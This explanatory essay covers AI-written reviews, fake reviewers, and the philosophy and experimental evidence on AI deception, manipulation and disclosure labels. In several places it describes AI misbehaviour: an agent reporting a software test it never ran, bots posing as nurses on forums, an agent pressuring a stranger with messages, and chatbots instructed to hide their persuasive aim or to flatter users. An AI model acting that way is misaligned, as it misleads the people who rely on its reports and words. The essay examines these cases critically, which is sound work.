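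Since May 2022, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has banned traders from submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews to promote products, and from claiming that reviews come from real buyers without taking reasonable steps to check. The UK and the EU treat these practices as unfair in all circumstances, so an enforcer doesn't have to show that a particular fake was likely to change anyone's decision. In both places, as in the US, a seller who invents a buyer can't use the fact that a machine wrote the review as a defence. Someone who uses a model to describe a product they own hasn't written a fake review.

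### Why the invented buyer misleads when the kettle is good

The rule applies to the seller who invented a buyer, even if everything the review says about the kettle is true. Shoppers use reviews as evidence, and true claims from an invented buyer aren't necessarily evidence.

Suppose a shopper thinks a kettle is as likely to be good as bad. Real buyers praise good kettles 80% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time. Out of 100 reviews of good kettles and 100 of bad ones, 100 would be favourable, and 80 of those would be about good kettles. Reading a favourable review by a real buyer therefore raises her probability that the kettle is good from 0.5 to 0.8.

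Now suppose that half of all reviews are generated praise, which sellers post whatever the kettle is like. Of the 100 reviews of good kettles, 50 are generated, and 40 of the remaining 50 are favourable, which makes 90. Of the 100 reviews of bad kettles, 50 are generated and 10 of the rest are favourable, which makes 60. Her probability after reading a favourable review is then:

90 / (90 + 60) = 0.6

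She can't tell which reviews are generated, so she has to trust the real ones less too. A favourable review used to multiply the odds that the kettle was good by 4, and now multiplies them by only 1.5. If each review is real or generated independently of the others, she now needs four favourable reviews to be at least as confident as one used to make her.

Unfavourable reviews keep their value in this example because nobody is generating them. After reading one, she should put the probability that the kettle is good at 0.2, with or without the generated praise. This may be one reason some sellers try to hide unfavourable reviews. In November 2026 the fashion retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million to settle FTC allegations, which included suppressing negative reviews, according to *Shein to pay $100 million to settle federal claims* (CBS News, 2026). Shein did not admit liability, according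 to *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* (D'Innocenzio, 2026), but the order prohibits it from suppressing negative reviews in future. If a page shows only praise, the next review on it will be favourable whether the kettle is good or bad.

If the shopper could identify the generated reviews, she should give them no weight. The seller would have posted praise whether the kettle was good or bad, so his review leaves the probability that it is good at 0.5, even if it turns out to be excellent. Someone who relies on the invented buyer may well end up with a good kettle, but she had less reason to expect one than she thought.

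A review from an invented buyer is a misrepresentation even if the seller invents buyers only for kettles he has tested and found to be good. His reviews would then depend on the kettle's quality, and a shopper who knew his policy could learn something from them, but only the result of a seller's test, which he could have printed in the product description under his own name. He invents a customer because shoppers give more weight to a stranger who has nothing to sell, which is a good reason to call the misrepresentation material even when the facts about the kettle are right. The invented customer also reports months of daily use, and a test in the seller's kitchen is poor evidence of how long a kettle lasts.

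### One experience, counted a hundred times

A review's rating also counts toward the product's average, which can mislead shoppers even if the text of every review is accurate. Suppose 20 buyers have given a kettle an average of 3 stars. One owner then has a model rewrite her review in a hundred different styles, and posts each version under a new name with 5 stars. The average rises to 4.67. Each version may describe her experience accurately, but a shopper will think a hundred people had it.

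The same thing happens to a shopper who reads the text and ignores the stars. With the figures above and no generated praise, favourable reviews from three different owners would raise her probability from 0.5 to about 0.98. If all three came from one owner, it should rise only to 0.8, because the second and third add no new information.

Ratings from real people can also distort a product's average. In a case against the review platform Sitejabber, the FTC objected to ratings from surveys that shoppers answered before receiving their purchases. The shoppers may have answered honestly, but they were rating the shopping experience, not the product. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Charges Consumer Review Platform with Misrepresenting Product Reviews* reports that without the survey ratings, one business would have had 1,443 reviews and an average of 2.19 stars.

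Employees who review their firm's products comply with the US rule on insiders if they clearly say they work there. But FTC staff warn that the firm may still be deceiving people if those reviews materially raise the average rating, because some shoppers look only at the stars. This is also a reason to count a rating without text as a review, as the US rule does. One review platform told the FTC that such ratings were virtually useless to other consumers, but the agency replied that people may rely on them.

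### Four honest kinds of AI-written review

A model can help write a review without inventing a reviewer. How much a shopper should trust the review depends mainly on where the facts came from and whether someone checked that the finished text states them correctly.

A review that a kettle's owner dictates is probably the easiest to get right, because she can check every sentence against her memory. An accurate draft contains what she reported, about as strongly as she put it, and no other claims about the kettle. She may notice an invented detail, such as a quiet boil, but changes of emphasis are harder to spot. The AI might turn "the lid is a bit stiff" into "the lid closes securely", or "it's fine" into "I couldn't be happier". The second change affects only her opinion, so the US rule wouldn't cover it even if a business had made it, but it still misleads shoppers.

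A model can also exaggerate how much experience the reviewer has. The FTC said that someone who tastes a restaurant's food without visiting the restaurant has legitimate experience, as long as they don't present it as more than it was. Likewise, an owner who has used her kettle twice can review it, but she should delete "a daily essential" from the draft.

A review is more likely to be inaccurate if the shop supplies the words. If a shop turns a customer's four-star rating into a paragraph and asks her to approve it, she may approve false details because she is in a hurry and they sound plausible. FTC staff tell businesses not to provide the text of a testimonial without a reasonable basis for thinking that it is true of that person's experience. In one case, the FTC alleged that Google gave radio presenters a standard script for endorsing a smartphone and refused to provide the phone when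 they asked for it. A four-star rating is a slightly better basis than that, but it doesn't show what the customer thought of particular features.

A summary of buyers' reviews has a different standard of accuracy, because it doesn't describe one person's experience. It should give readers roughly the same impression as reading all the reviews. Suppose 30 of 200 reviewers mention a leak, and the summary reads, "Buyers praise its speed and its looks." That is true, but it doesn't tell shoppers that 15% of reviewers reported a leak. The US rule on suppression covers shops that leave out negative reviews while implying that they show most or all reviews. A shop that displays all 200 may comply, but someone who reads only the summary is hardly better off than if the shop had deleted the complaints.

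As well as reporting complaints in proportion, an accurate summary needs to include rare but serious ones. If two buyers out of 200 got an electric shock, most shoppers would want to know, but a summary of the most common themes would leave it out. A summary can also repeat claims from fake reviews, or complaints about a lid that the maker has since redesigned. If it has a star rating, that rating shouldn't count towards the average, because the buyers' own ratings already do.

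Measurements are a third possible source. A person or a machine tests the kettle, and a model writes up the results. The figures must come from a real test, and the review should give the conditions. For example, a 2,200-watt kettle needs at least 2 minutes 42 seconds to boil a litre of water that starts at 15°C, but only 2 minutes 23 seconds if the water starts at 25°C. A review that omits the starting temperature could make one of two identical kettles look faster. The tester may also have tried only one kettle of that type, which may be better or worse than most. If the seller ran the test, the review should disclose that, because the test wasn't independent.

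The model may also add claims that the data doesn't support. Given a kettle's measured weight, a model that has read thousands of kettle reviews may well add that the kettle is "comfortable to pour", which the test didn't measure. The simplest check is to find the entry in the test log that supports each sentence, and delete any sentence without one.

The fourth kind is a review by an agent that ran the software it describes. Suppose an agent installs an accounting program, imports 500 invoices, and finds that the program drops the last row each time. It can report this much as a human tester could, whether or not it is conscious. An accurate review would name the version and the task, and somebody should keep the logs. The most worrying failure is a review of a run that didn't happen. If the installation crashes and the agent has been told to deliver a review, it may describe what accounting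 programs usually do.

An agent's run may also be a poor guide to a person's experience with the product. If the agent sends commands directly to the program, it may never see the confusing menu that makes people give up. Running it a hundred times wouldn't help much, because every run would skip the menu. A hundred runs by one agent are therefore less informative than reports from a hundred different users, and the operator shouldn't post them as a hundred reviews.

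A review openly labelled as an AI agent's would not obviously be fake under US or UK law. The US rule defines a consumer review as an evaluation by a real or purported consumer, and the UK definition of a fake review concerns reviews that purport to reflect a person's experience. If the operator posts the same text as a customer's review, he falsely represents that such a customer exists, even though the agent's test of the product was real.

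### Can an AI review what it can't taste or feel?

Someone might object that a language model has nothing to review, because it has never used the product and can't taste soup or feel whether a handle is too hot.

The premise seems right for an ordinary language model, and it rules out some sentences. If a model writes "I found the soup too salty" and the "I" doesn't refer to a person, the sentence isn't an accurate report of anybody's experience. But many of the things shoppers want to know can be learned without tasting or touching the product. A thermometer can show that the handle reaches 60°C, and a count of reviews can show that 40 of 200 buyers found it too hot to hold. A colour-blind shop assistant could accurately tell a customer that most buyers thought a paint looked greener than it did on the tin. The objection hardly applies to the accounting program, since nobody needs to taste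 or feel anything to discover that a row is missing.

The objection is stronger for products that people buy mainly for how they taste, smell or feel, such as soup, perfume or mattresses. Measurements cover less of what matters about these products, so a model has to rely on reports from people who have tried them. If nobody has tried a new soup yet, the model has no reports to use.

An AI could still predict, from the amount of salt in the recipe, that most people will probably find the soup too salty. This could be useful, and it might even be a better guide than one diner's opinion, but the AI has to word it as a prediction. A cook who reads a recipe and says the soup will come out too salty is doing much the same thing, and nobody thinks she is claiming to have eaten it.

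## Deception about who or what is writing

If the seller who invented a customer to review a kettle cuts the review down to the boiling time and the stiff lid, he is no longer lying. But shoppers will still think a customer wrote it, as he intends.

### Lying, misleading and keeping quiet

A person can lie without deceiving anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the example of a prisoner in a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, who tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The prisoner thinks this is false, but the comrade happens to be there. The prisoner has lied without deceiving the guards about where to look, because their belief is true.

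People can also deceive without lying. An unmarried man can wear a wedding ring to seem married, or a householder can pack a suitcase in front of a suspected thief to suggest he is going away. People can even deceive with a true statement, which philosophers call paltering. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has been ill for the past two weeks. That is true, but she went on a date with him last night. The seller's shortened review is also paltering.

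It is less clear when silence deceives. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count it as deception to let someone keep a false belief, as parents do when they don't correct a child who believes in Santa Claus. They also count keeping someone from learning a truth, for example by hiding the newspaper page that reports an earthquake. Critics reply that the person who misses the report is only ignorant, and that not knowing the capital of Estonia, for example, is different from thinking it is Riga.

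The same distinction applies to AI text. A reader who thinks a nurse wrote a forum post has a false belief if a bot wrote it, but a reader who never wonders who wrote a bus timetable has no false belief about its author, even if a model wrote it. On the critics' view, an operator who doesn't disclose that AI wrote a text deceives only the readers who assumed a person did.

### Manipulation

Philosophers agree less about manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts into three kinds. Some say that manipulators bypass people's reasoning, perhaps by influencing them without their noticing. This fits subliminal advertising but not nagging, which people notice. Others say that manipulators trick people into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or excessive guilt. A third group treats manipulation as pressure that falls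 short of coercion, which covers nagging but leaves out tricks. Some philosophers therefore count either trickery or pressure as manipulation, and some doubt that any definition covers every case.

The forum persona tricks readers, because the invented nurse leads them to give its argument more weight than it deserves. An agent that openly identifies itself as an AI can still manipulate people through pressure, for example by sending a stranger a fourth message about how disappointing their silence is.

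Manipulation can benefit the person being manipulated, so harm can't be the only thing wrong with it. Many philosophers think it also interferes with people's ability to make their own decisions. Few think it is always wrong, since an interrogator might manipulate a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. The more common view is that manipulation is a reason against a post, but other reasons can outweigh it.

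### Does deception require intent?

On the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers would say she has deceived him by accident, while others would say she has only misled him.

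The disagreement matters more for AI, because philosophers also dispute whether models have intentions. An operator who tells a model to pose as a nurse clearly intends to deceive. But a political campaign might have a model write thousands of personalised text messages, some containing falsehoods that nobody on the staff knows about. If deception requires intent and the model has none, nobody has deceived the voters who believe those falsehoods.

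*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) defines deception as a deliberate act, but also says that humanlike design can deceive people when its designers didn't intend it to. The framework has four levels. A machine at the lowest level makes no humanlike claims. At the second level, it has humanlike features but reminds users that it is a machine. At the third, it implies that it has goals of its own, and at the highest, it claims feelings or a lasting self. An agent that writes "I'm an AI, and your essay moved me deeply" would be at the highest level, even though it has told the reader what it is.

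Some humanlike design hardly misleads anyone. People know that Amazon's Alexa isn't a woman, but they go along with the voice. The media scholar Simone Natale calls this "banal deception". *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) applies the idea to chatbots, whose users may play a part in their own deception. The forum persona is different because its readers haven't agreed to pretend anything.

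### Tarsney's account

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), the philosopher Christian Tarsney argues that we should judge AI-written text by its effects, for two main reasons. It is hard to establish what a model believes or intends, if anything, and a system that can persuade people to buy a harmful product is dangerous whatever is going on inside it.

Tarsney also wants stricter standards for AI than for people. We tolerate a car maker that advertises a safety award without mentioning that a rival won a more credible one, because people expect this of advertisers and nobody is so much cleverer than everyone else that the damage becomes severe. An AI system may be able to do far more damage with the same mild methods, because it can tailor a message to each of millions of people.

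The account depends on what Tarsney calls semi-ideal conditions. A person is in them, with respect to some question or choice, if she has seen all the publicly available information relevant to it and has had enough time to think it over. Tarsney doesn't assume that she reasons well. The definitions are then:

- A statement is *deceptive* about a question if it tends to move the reader's beliefs further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions.
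- A statement is *manipulative* about a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under those conditions.

Suppose a shopper thinks there is a 50% chance that a kettle will last five years, but would say 60% if she read everything available and thought it over. A review that moves her estimate to 40% or 80% is deceptive, because it leaves her 20 points away from her considered view instead of 10. A review that raises it to 65% isn't deceptive, even if it is more enthusiastic than the evidence justifies.

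Tarsney doesn't compare readers' beliefs with the truth. A system that aimed to give people true beliefs might hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects so that they would correctly conclude that vaccines are generally safe. Tarsney thinks AI systems shouldn't be paternalistic in this way, partly because their developers would end up deciding what everyone ought to believe.

### Two cases on this account

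The kettle that the invented buyer praises might really be excellent. The shopper starts out 50% confident that it's good, the review raises her confidence to 80%, and full information would raise it to 95%. The review isn't deceptive about the kettle, because it moves her closer to the view she would hold with full information. If she would also have chosen the kettle with that information, the review isn't manipulative either.

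Tarsney may be able to avoid this result. "Endorse" means the better-informed shopper would approve of the belief as appropriate in her actual circumstances. She might say, "All you had was a review by a customer who didn't exist, so you should have stayed at 50%." On that reading the review is deceptive, but we have to ask what her evidence supported as well as where her beliefs ended up.

The review seems clearly deceptive about whether a customer wrote it, but it may not count as deceptive under the definition. Semi-ideal conditions include only publicly available information, and perhaps only the seller knows that he made the buyer up. A shopper who had read everything on the internet might still believe the buyer was real. Taken literally, the definition excludes fake reviews whose sellers hide the fabrication well enough.

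The account works better for the forum persona. Suppose an operator runs fifty personas, all presented as nurses who want longer night shifts, when public surveys show that most nurses want shorter ones. A reader who concludes that nurses support longer shifts has therefore moved away from what she would believe under semi-ideal conditions. The posts are deceptive about nurses' opinions even if each makes a reasonable argument about shifts.

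### Objections to judging by effects

A second objection is that how someone arrives at a belief also matters. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) argues that deception always does "process harm" because it gets around people's ability to decide rationally. One of its examples is a model that signals that it is human. Tarsney chooses to look at outcomes instead, because people sometimes reach good decisions without deliberating, for example by trusting a reliable adviser. That is a fair point about advisers who have earned that trust, but the invented nurse has done nothing to earn it.

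The account also seems lenient towards people who deceive poor reasoners. Suppose a man would still believe that copper bracelets cure arthritis after reading all the evidence. An AI advertisement that makes him more confident of this isn't deceptive by Tarsney's definition. Allowing this avoids paternalism, but the drawback could be serious, since people who sell false cures look for customers like him.

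Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that accounts like Tarsney's include simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and give researchers little guidance on what to look for inside a model. Berger instead uses "g-beliefs" and "g-desires", which are any internal states that guide behaviour in the way beliefs and desires do, so even a thermostat has very limited ones. Under this definition, a system strategically deceives someone if it causes them to hold a false belief, has a g-belief that the belief is false, and acts as it does because it has a g-desire for them to hold that belief and a g-belief that its behaviour will produce it.

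By this test, an agent that falsely claims to be a nurse is a strategic deceiver if it does so because the claim will win people over, but not if it writes "as a nurse" only because similar posts often contain the phrase. The two definitions may suit different purposes, since this difference would matter to someone deciding whether the agent is safe to use but much less to the reader, who believes the claim either way.

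Tarsney admits that testing the effects directly isn't practical, because even one model would take thousands of hours of people's work. Tarsney proposes "defensive" AI systems that would add context to misleading statements. Another proposal is "extreme transparency", under which AI-written text would identify the exact model and come with the prompt and the full unedited output. Transparency would help expose the well-hidden seller, because anyone could read his request for a review by a delighted customer. The owner who dictated her review would have little to fear, since her prompt would contain her own notes. But people might reasonably want to keep other prompts private, such as one asking for help with a letter to an estranged brother.

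### Is it wrong to pass an AI off as a person?

We can ask whether it is wrong to let readers think a person is writing when everything in the text is true, even without settling on a definition. One argument that it is wrong follows.

1. Readers assume that a person wrote the text.
2. That assumption is material to what they decide or do.
3. The operator knows this.
4. So an operator who says nothing deceives readers about something that matters to them, and this wrongs them unless he has a good enough excuse.

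### What readers assume

People don't assume that a writer worked unaided. They don't take a well-spelt review as evidence that its writer can spell, because they know about spell-checkers. Someone who gets a form letter with a bank manager's printed signature doesn't think the manager wrote it personally. Many readers also know that politicians use speechwriters and footballers use ghostwriters.

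A few fans may wrongly believe that the footballer wrote every word of his memoir, but he did play in the matches, and he has put his name to the account of them. Readers usually trust that some real person had the experiences or holds the views in the text, and has chosen to share them. Understood this way, the first premise is more plausible, and the argument no longer applies to ghostwriters, spell-checkers or the owner who dictated her review, though it still applies to the invented buyer and the forum persona.

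The assumption may be weakening. Collins (2026), in *Stuck in the Turing Matrix*, argues that many people now routinely judge whether a person or a machine produced something. Collins collected Reddit posts and comments that discussed AI, including 8,263 from a forum critical of work, 4,426 from a forum for professors and 2,716 from a dating forum. Collins used software to group them by pairs of words that often appeared together, then charted the groups by whether they concerned deception, inauthenticity, both or neither.

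The professors complained about AI-written coursework, which Collins classed as both deceptive and inauthentic, and about AI-written emails from students. Workers who had to use AI for programming complained that the code didn't work, which Collins classed as inauthentic but not deceptive, since nobody had hidden where it came from. These forums attract people with grievances, and Collins decided how to classify each group, so we can't tell from the study how common such complaints are. But the findings suggest that people who object to AI text aren't always complaining about deception.

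If everyone came to assume that any forum account might be a bot, the first premise would be false on forums, and an operator who didn't disclose a bot would deceive fewer people. It would be odd, though, for the operators whose bots caused this suspicion to use it as an excuse. It also wouldn't excuse an operator who claims to be a nurse, because he makes that claim to overcome the suspicion.

### When authorship is material

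Whether it matters who wrote a text depends on what the reader wants from it.

Suppose a woman misses her sister's birthday and asks a model to help her apologise. If she explains what she regrets and sends a draft she agrees with, the apology is hers even though the model chose the words, much as it would be with a printed card. But she hasn't apologised if an agent notices the missed birthday and sends the message without the woman's knowledge. Her sister may not mind who chose the words, but she would want to know whether the woman was sorry.

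The words matter more in a dating message, because the reader is trying to learn what the sender is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats dressing up for a date as innocuous, though one smart outfit shows little of how a person looks every day. Help with an opening line seems similar. A man who pastes in a model's replies for three weeks gives his match a false idea of his wit and of how much attention he pays her, and she may have little else to judge him by. One group of posts in Collins's dating forum was about men who use AI to write to women.

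People might not be able to tell an AI imitation from the real person, even when they know that person. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system to imitate one of the researchers, using ten years of that person's messages, and tested it on the researcher's friends and colleagues. When they chatted with both the system and the real person, they identified the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. When they chatted with the system and a friend who was also imitating the researcher, they picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. With so few rounds, neither result is distinguishable from guessing. Someone who has never met the sender would presumably find it harder.

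A personal story in a support group, such as one about a father who died in May, invites sympathy and shows others how someone coped. Both depend on a real person having lost their father. An accurate general description of grief might be just as useful, but it shouldn't be presented as anybody's story.

A reader can judge a flapjack recipe by baking it, so it hardly matters who wrote it. The important thing is whether anyone has tested it, particularly for something like home-canned beans, where the wrong timing can cause food poisoning. "My grandmother made this every winter" suggests that someone has tested the recipe.

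Many people read thrillers for the plot, which is the same whoever wrote it. Others want to support a human writer, or enjoy a story partly because another person imagined it. Those preferences seem reasonable, since people also pay more for an original painting than for a perfect copy. Authorship probably matters to enough readers that a publisher shouldn't lie about it, but a deceived reader who only wanted the plot has lost much less than someone deceived by the fake support-group post.

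### What the operator knows, and what silence does

An operator who writes a biography for his bot can hardly claim he didn't expect people to believe it. If the agent made up the nurse without his knowledge, he may only have been careless. But if he finds out and leaves the posts up, he is deliberately letting readers keep a false belief.

People don't have to correct every mistake they notice. A man in a wig needn't tell his colleagues that he is bald, because his hair isn't material to them. But who wrote a review is material to its readers, and an operator who posts AI-written text among customer reviews does more than fail to correct a mistake. By putting the text where readers expect customers to write, he creates the evidence that misleads them, just as the householder with the suitcase misleads people without saying that he is going on holiday.

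The argument therefore applies to the shortened kettle review that opened this section, but not to a shop that has a model write its opening hours. Few customers assume anything about who wrote the hours, and it wouldn't matter if they did.

### Sports Illustrated and pen names

In 2023 the technology site Futurism reported that *Sports Illustrated* had published product articles under the names of people who didn't exist. One, "Drew Ortiz", supposedly spent his time "camping, hiking, or just back on his parents' farm". Futurism found his portrait on a website that sells AI-generated headshots. After Futurism contacted the magazine's publisher, the Arena Group, the invented authors disappeared from the magazine's site.

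Arena said that an outside company, AdVon Commerce, had supplied the articles and let writers use pen names to protect their privacy. Arena condemned the practice and ended the partnership. Subbu Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University, wasn't persuaded. In *Authenticity In The AI Content Era Will Not Come Cheap*, he thinks the prose looked machine-made, but that the bigger problem was the title on Ortiz's page, "Product Reviews Team Member", because readers expect someone with that title to have assessed the products.

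Even if AdVon's writers were people, as Arena's explanation implied, the author pages were still misleading. A pen name would have been enough to protect a writer's privacy, but Ortiz's page also included a photo, a farm and a love of camping, which made Ortiz seem knowledgeable about outdoor equipment. Arena had disclosed that a third party provided the articles, but not that Ortiz was invented.

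Ordinary pen names can mislead people too. Mary Ann Evans published her novels as George Eliot, and some Victorian readers no doubt assumed that the author was a man and would have taken the books less seriously if they had known she was a woman. The argument above seems to imply that she wronged them, which is hard to accept. The best reply is probably that a fact isn't material just because a prejudiced reader would act on it. The author's sex gave readers no good reason to think better or worse of her novels.

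Defenders of the story with an invented author could say that readers who avoid AI fiction are prejudiced in the same way. That is a reasonable argument about readers who only care whether the sentences are good. It is less convincing about readers who want to support a living writer, because Evans was a real person who was paid for her books, and an invented author can't be paid. The deception can also be worse if the biography claims relevant experience. Readers told that the author spent twenty years as a detective may trust the book's account of police work, much as *Sports Illustrated*'s readers may have trusted Ortiz about volleyballs.

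### Dennett on "counterfeit people"

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to all AI impersonation of humans, whatever the text was about. His 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length, compares AI systems that pass for human with counterfeit money. Societies have long punished counterfeiters severely because forged money undermines trust. Dennett thought "counterfeit people" would also undermine trust between people, and he wanted to outlaw both making them and passing them on.

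He gave three main reasons. People, even experts, find it almost impossible not to treat something that talks sensibly as a person. Democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and counterfeit people could distract and frighten citizens into accepting policies that leave them open to more manipulation. Finally, these systems can reproduce, unlike nuclear bombs. He proposed watermarks like the hidden pattern that protects banknotes, with "horrific penalties" for removing them.

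A seller who invents a buyer to praise a good kettle does harm even if the shopper is happy with it, because the fake review reduces the trust that honest reviewers depend on. In the same way, someone who unknowingly takes a forged note and spends it the next day has lost nothing, but the forger has still made everyone's money a little less trustworthy.

Several critics doubt the comparison with counterfeit money. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, argues that forgery mainly hurt rulers, who relied on controlling the currency, and that forged coins sometimes helped trade when gold and silver were scarce. Schliesser also denies that liberal democracies run on informed consent. In practice, parties, the press and interest groups make up for what voters don't know. This weakens Dennett's prediction of disaster, but a forum full of invented nurses could also mislead the journalists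 and interest groups that voters rely on.

Some of Daily Nous's readers thought that Dennett had contradicted himself. His best-known idea, the intentional stance, is that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as having them helps us predict what it does. These readers asked what makes a chatbot counterfeit if it is useful to treat it as a person. Another reader answered that Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person. That distinction seems to answer the objection, since even if the bot had beliefs, the forum persona would be deceptive because the bot had never worked as a nurse.

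The philosopher John Danaher, on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, suspects that some of the opposition to the technology comes from highly educated people whose advantages it threatens, though he accepts that some fears are legitimate. That motive may explain why some people find Dennett's argument attractive, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

Dennett still has supporters, including Marcus, whose *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans* calls for a US ban with exceptions for obvious parody. Marcus would also stop chatbots from using the first person. The argument about deception doesn't justify that rule, because "I found three kettles under £40" misleads nobody who knows that a chatbot is answering.

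Schliesser's more practical worry is that fear of fake people could lead to a surveillance society. A forum could keep out bots posing as nurses by making all members prove who they are. But a real nurse who wants to warn people about her hospital might post only if she can stay anonymous, so the rule could also keep out people with real nursing experience.

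## What a label saying "AI" changes, and what it does not

If passing an AI off as a person wrongs readers by giving them a false belief about the author, then telling them the truth should fix the problem. This would largely work for the forum persona. If the operator deleted the nurse's biography and marked every post "automated account", readers would no longer think a nurse was making the argument.

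Disclosure does less to address other complaints. A digest of reviews that leaves out 30 reports of a leak misleads buyers even if the shop labels it "AI-written". If an agent tells a stranger that her silence is disappointing, it puts pressure on her whether or not she knows it is an AI. If it sends her 200 messages she never asked for, she still has to delete them, even if they are all labelled.

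Sometimes a label doesn't correct the belief that matters. If a shop let reviewers tick a box marked "written with AI", a buyer who dictated her review to an AI could truthfully tick it, and so could a seller who invented a buyer. A shopper who sees the label above "I bought this kettle in March" will probably assume that a real buyer had some help with the wording. To correct that belief, the seller would have to add that no customer wrote the review, which would make it useless to him.

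### Do labels make AI text less persuasive?

Supporters of labels often hope that telling people a text is by an AI will make it less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Each person read a message by OpenAI's GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest were not told who wrote it.

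The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval -1.73 to 1.96), so any real effect was probably under two points. Nearly 95% of people who saw the AI label believed it, while only 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI had written the message. The label therefore changed what many people believed about the author but had little effect on how much the message persuaded them.

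This may not hold for reviews or personal stories. The messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, which can convince a reader regardless of who compiled them. But a claim like "I've used it every day since" is only useful if someone actually has. Gallegos and colleagues expect a larger penalty for AI text that sounds more human.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a similar test with live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each chatted with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 among people who saw a prominent AI label. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, who saw the same label along with the bot's instructions, including which side it would take and that it should hide its aim.

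At least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI, so they could learn little from the plain label. They had also been told that the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy, but only the third group saw that the bot had instructions to persuade them and to hide that aim. We can't tell which part of the longer notice made the difference, because everyone in the third group saw all of it. People might also stop noticing such notices if they saw them every day. Still, a shopper might learn more from "this chatbot has instructions to sell you our kettle" than from "you are talking to an AI".

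In the shopping experiments reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot tried to steer people's choices in a realistic online shop, and only 22.3% of them reported noticing any bias. After the researchers explained the manipulation, the sales rate fell by 5 percentage points among people who had seen an explicit disclosure during the task, and by almost exactly as much among people who hadn't. The disclosures followed the standards that online shops already use, and seem to have told people much less than the explanation did.

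Warnings can also lower people's opinion of a chatbot without reducing its influence on them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a quarrel of their own with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner saying that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. Banners warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less, but did not reliably make them less sure they were right or more willing to apologise.

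It is unclear why revealing the aim worked in the policy chats but warning about flattery didn't here. The policy bot pushed people towards somebody else's view, whereas the flattering bot agreed with what they probably already wanted to believe. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, and the warnings left that feeling intact. People may also accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them.

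### Why people mark down labelled text

Other experiments seem to contradict these results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people judged the same arguments significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI rather than a human. In another, people rated an adviser as less competent after learning it was an AI, but their view of the advice and their willingness to use it didn't change. The survey also mentions work that found little penalty from the AI label when the messages matched the reader's personality.

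The results may differ because the researchers measured different things. When people rate how persuasive an argument is, they may also be judging its author, and may rate an AI lower. Comparing their opinions of the policy before and after reading shows whether the argument changed their minds, even if they didn't notice the change. So a label could make people think less of an AI's text without reducing its influence on them.

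An AI label could even make things worse. The Debrief reports research in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible. One experiment isn't enough to show that labels usually have this effect, but it is a good reason not to treat a label as a warning about accuracy, especially since true and false statements can carry the same label.

People who admit to using AI can also lose others' trust. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported a series of experiments in which people trusted those who disclosed using AI for their work less than those who didn't mention it.

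### The incentive to say nothing

A penalty for disclosure gives people a reason not to disclose. Suppose that if the kettle's owner labels her review, she loses 10 of every 100 readers who would otherwise have believed her. If she leaves off the label and somebody finds out, she loses 50. On average, she loses fewer readers by leaving it off as long as the chance of being found out is below 20%, which it probably is for a short, tidy paragraph about a kettle.

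The seller who invented a buyer has even more reason to stay silent. To label the review honestly, he would have to admit that there was no customer, and he might lose 95 readers out of 100. If he would lose all 100 by being exposed, he can expect to lose fewer by staying silent unless he is more than 95% likely to be caught. If labels are voluntary, most labelled reviews will therefore come from people with little to hide, and readers will trust those reviews less. Readers may also start to assume that anything without a label is a person's own work, which helps the seller.

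This is the strongest reason to think that labels hurt honest users, but it doesn't show that every penalty is unfair. A woman who learns that a model wrote three weeks of her match's replies has good reason to think he is less witty than he seemed. The owner's readers have much less reason to think less of her, because her review wasn't meant to show how well she writes. They might reasonably worry that the model added something, but she can address that worry by checking the draft.

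A more specific label would help her, such as "I've owned this kettle since March, and an AI tidied up my notes." It would give a shopper most of the information they want, and the seller couldn't copy it without lying. Nobody can verify it from the text alone, but the same is true of "written with AI".

### Do models admit to being AI when somebody asks?

Readers don't have to rely on labels if they can ask a model whether it is an AI. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge et al., 2026) argues that a model should always answer this question directly and honestly when it is asked sincerely, even if the model is playing a character. On this view, the model can keep up a role, such as a maths tutor or a girlfriend, as long as it doesn't claim to be human.

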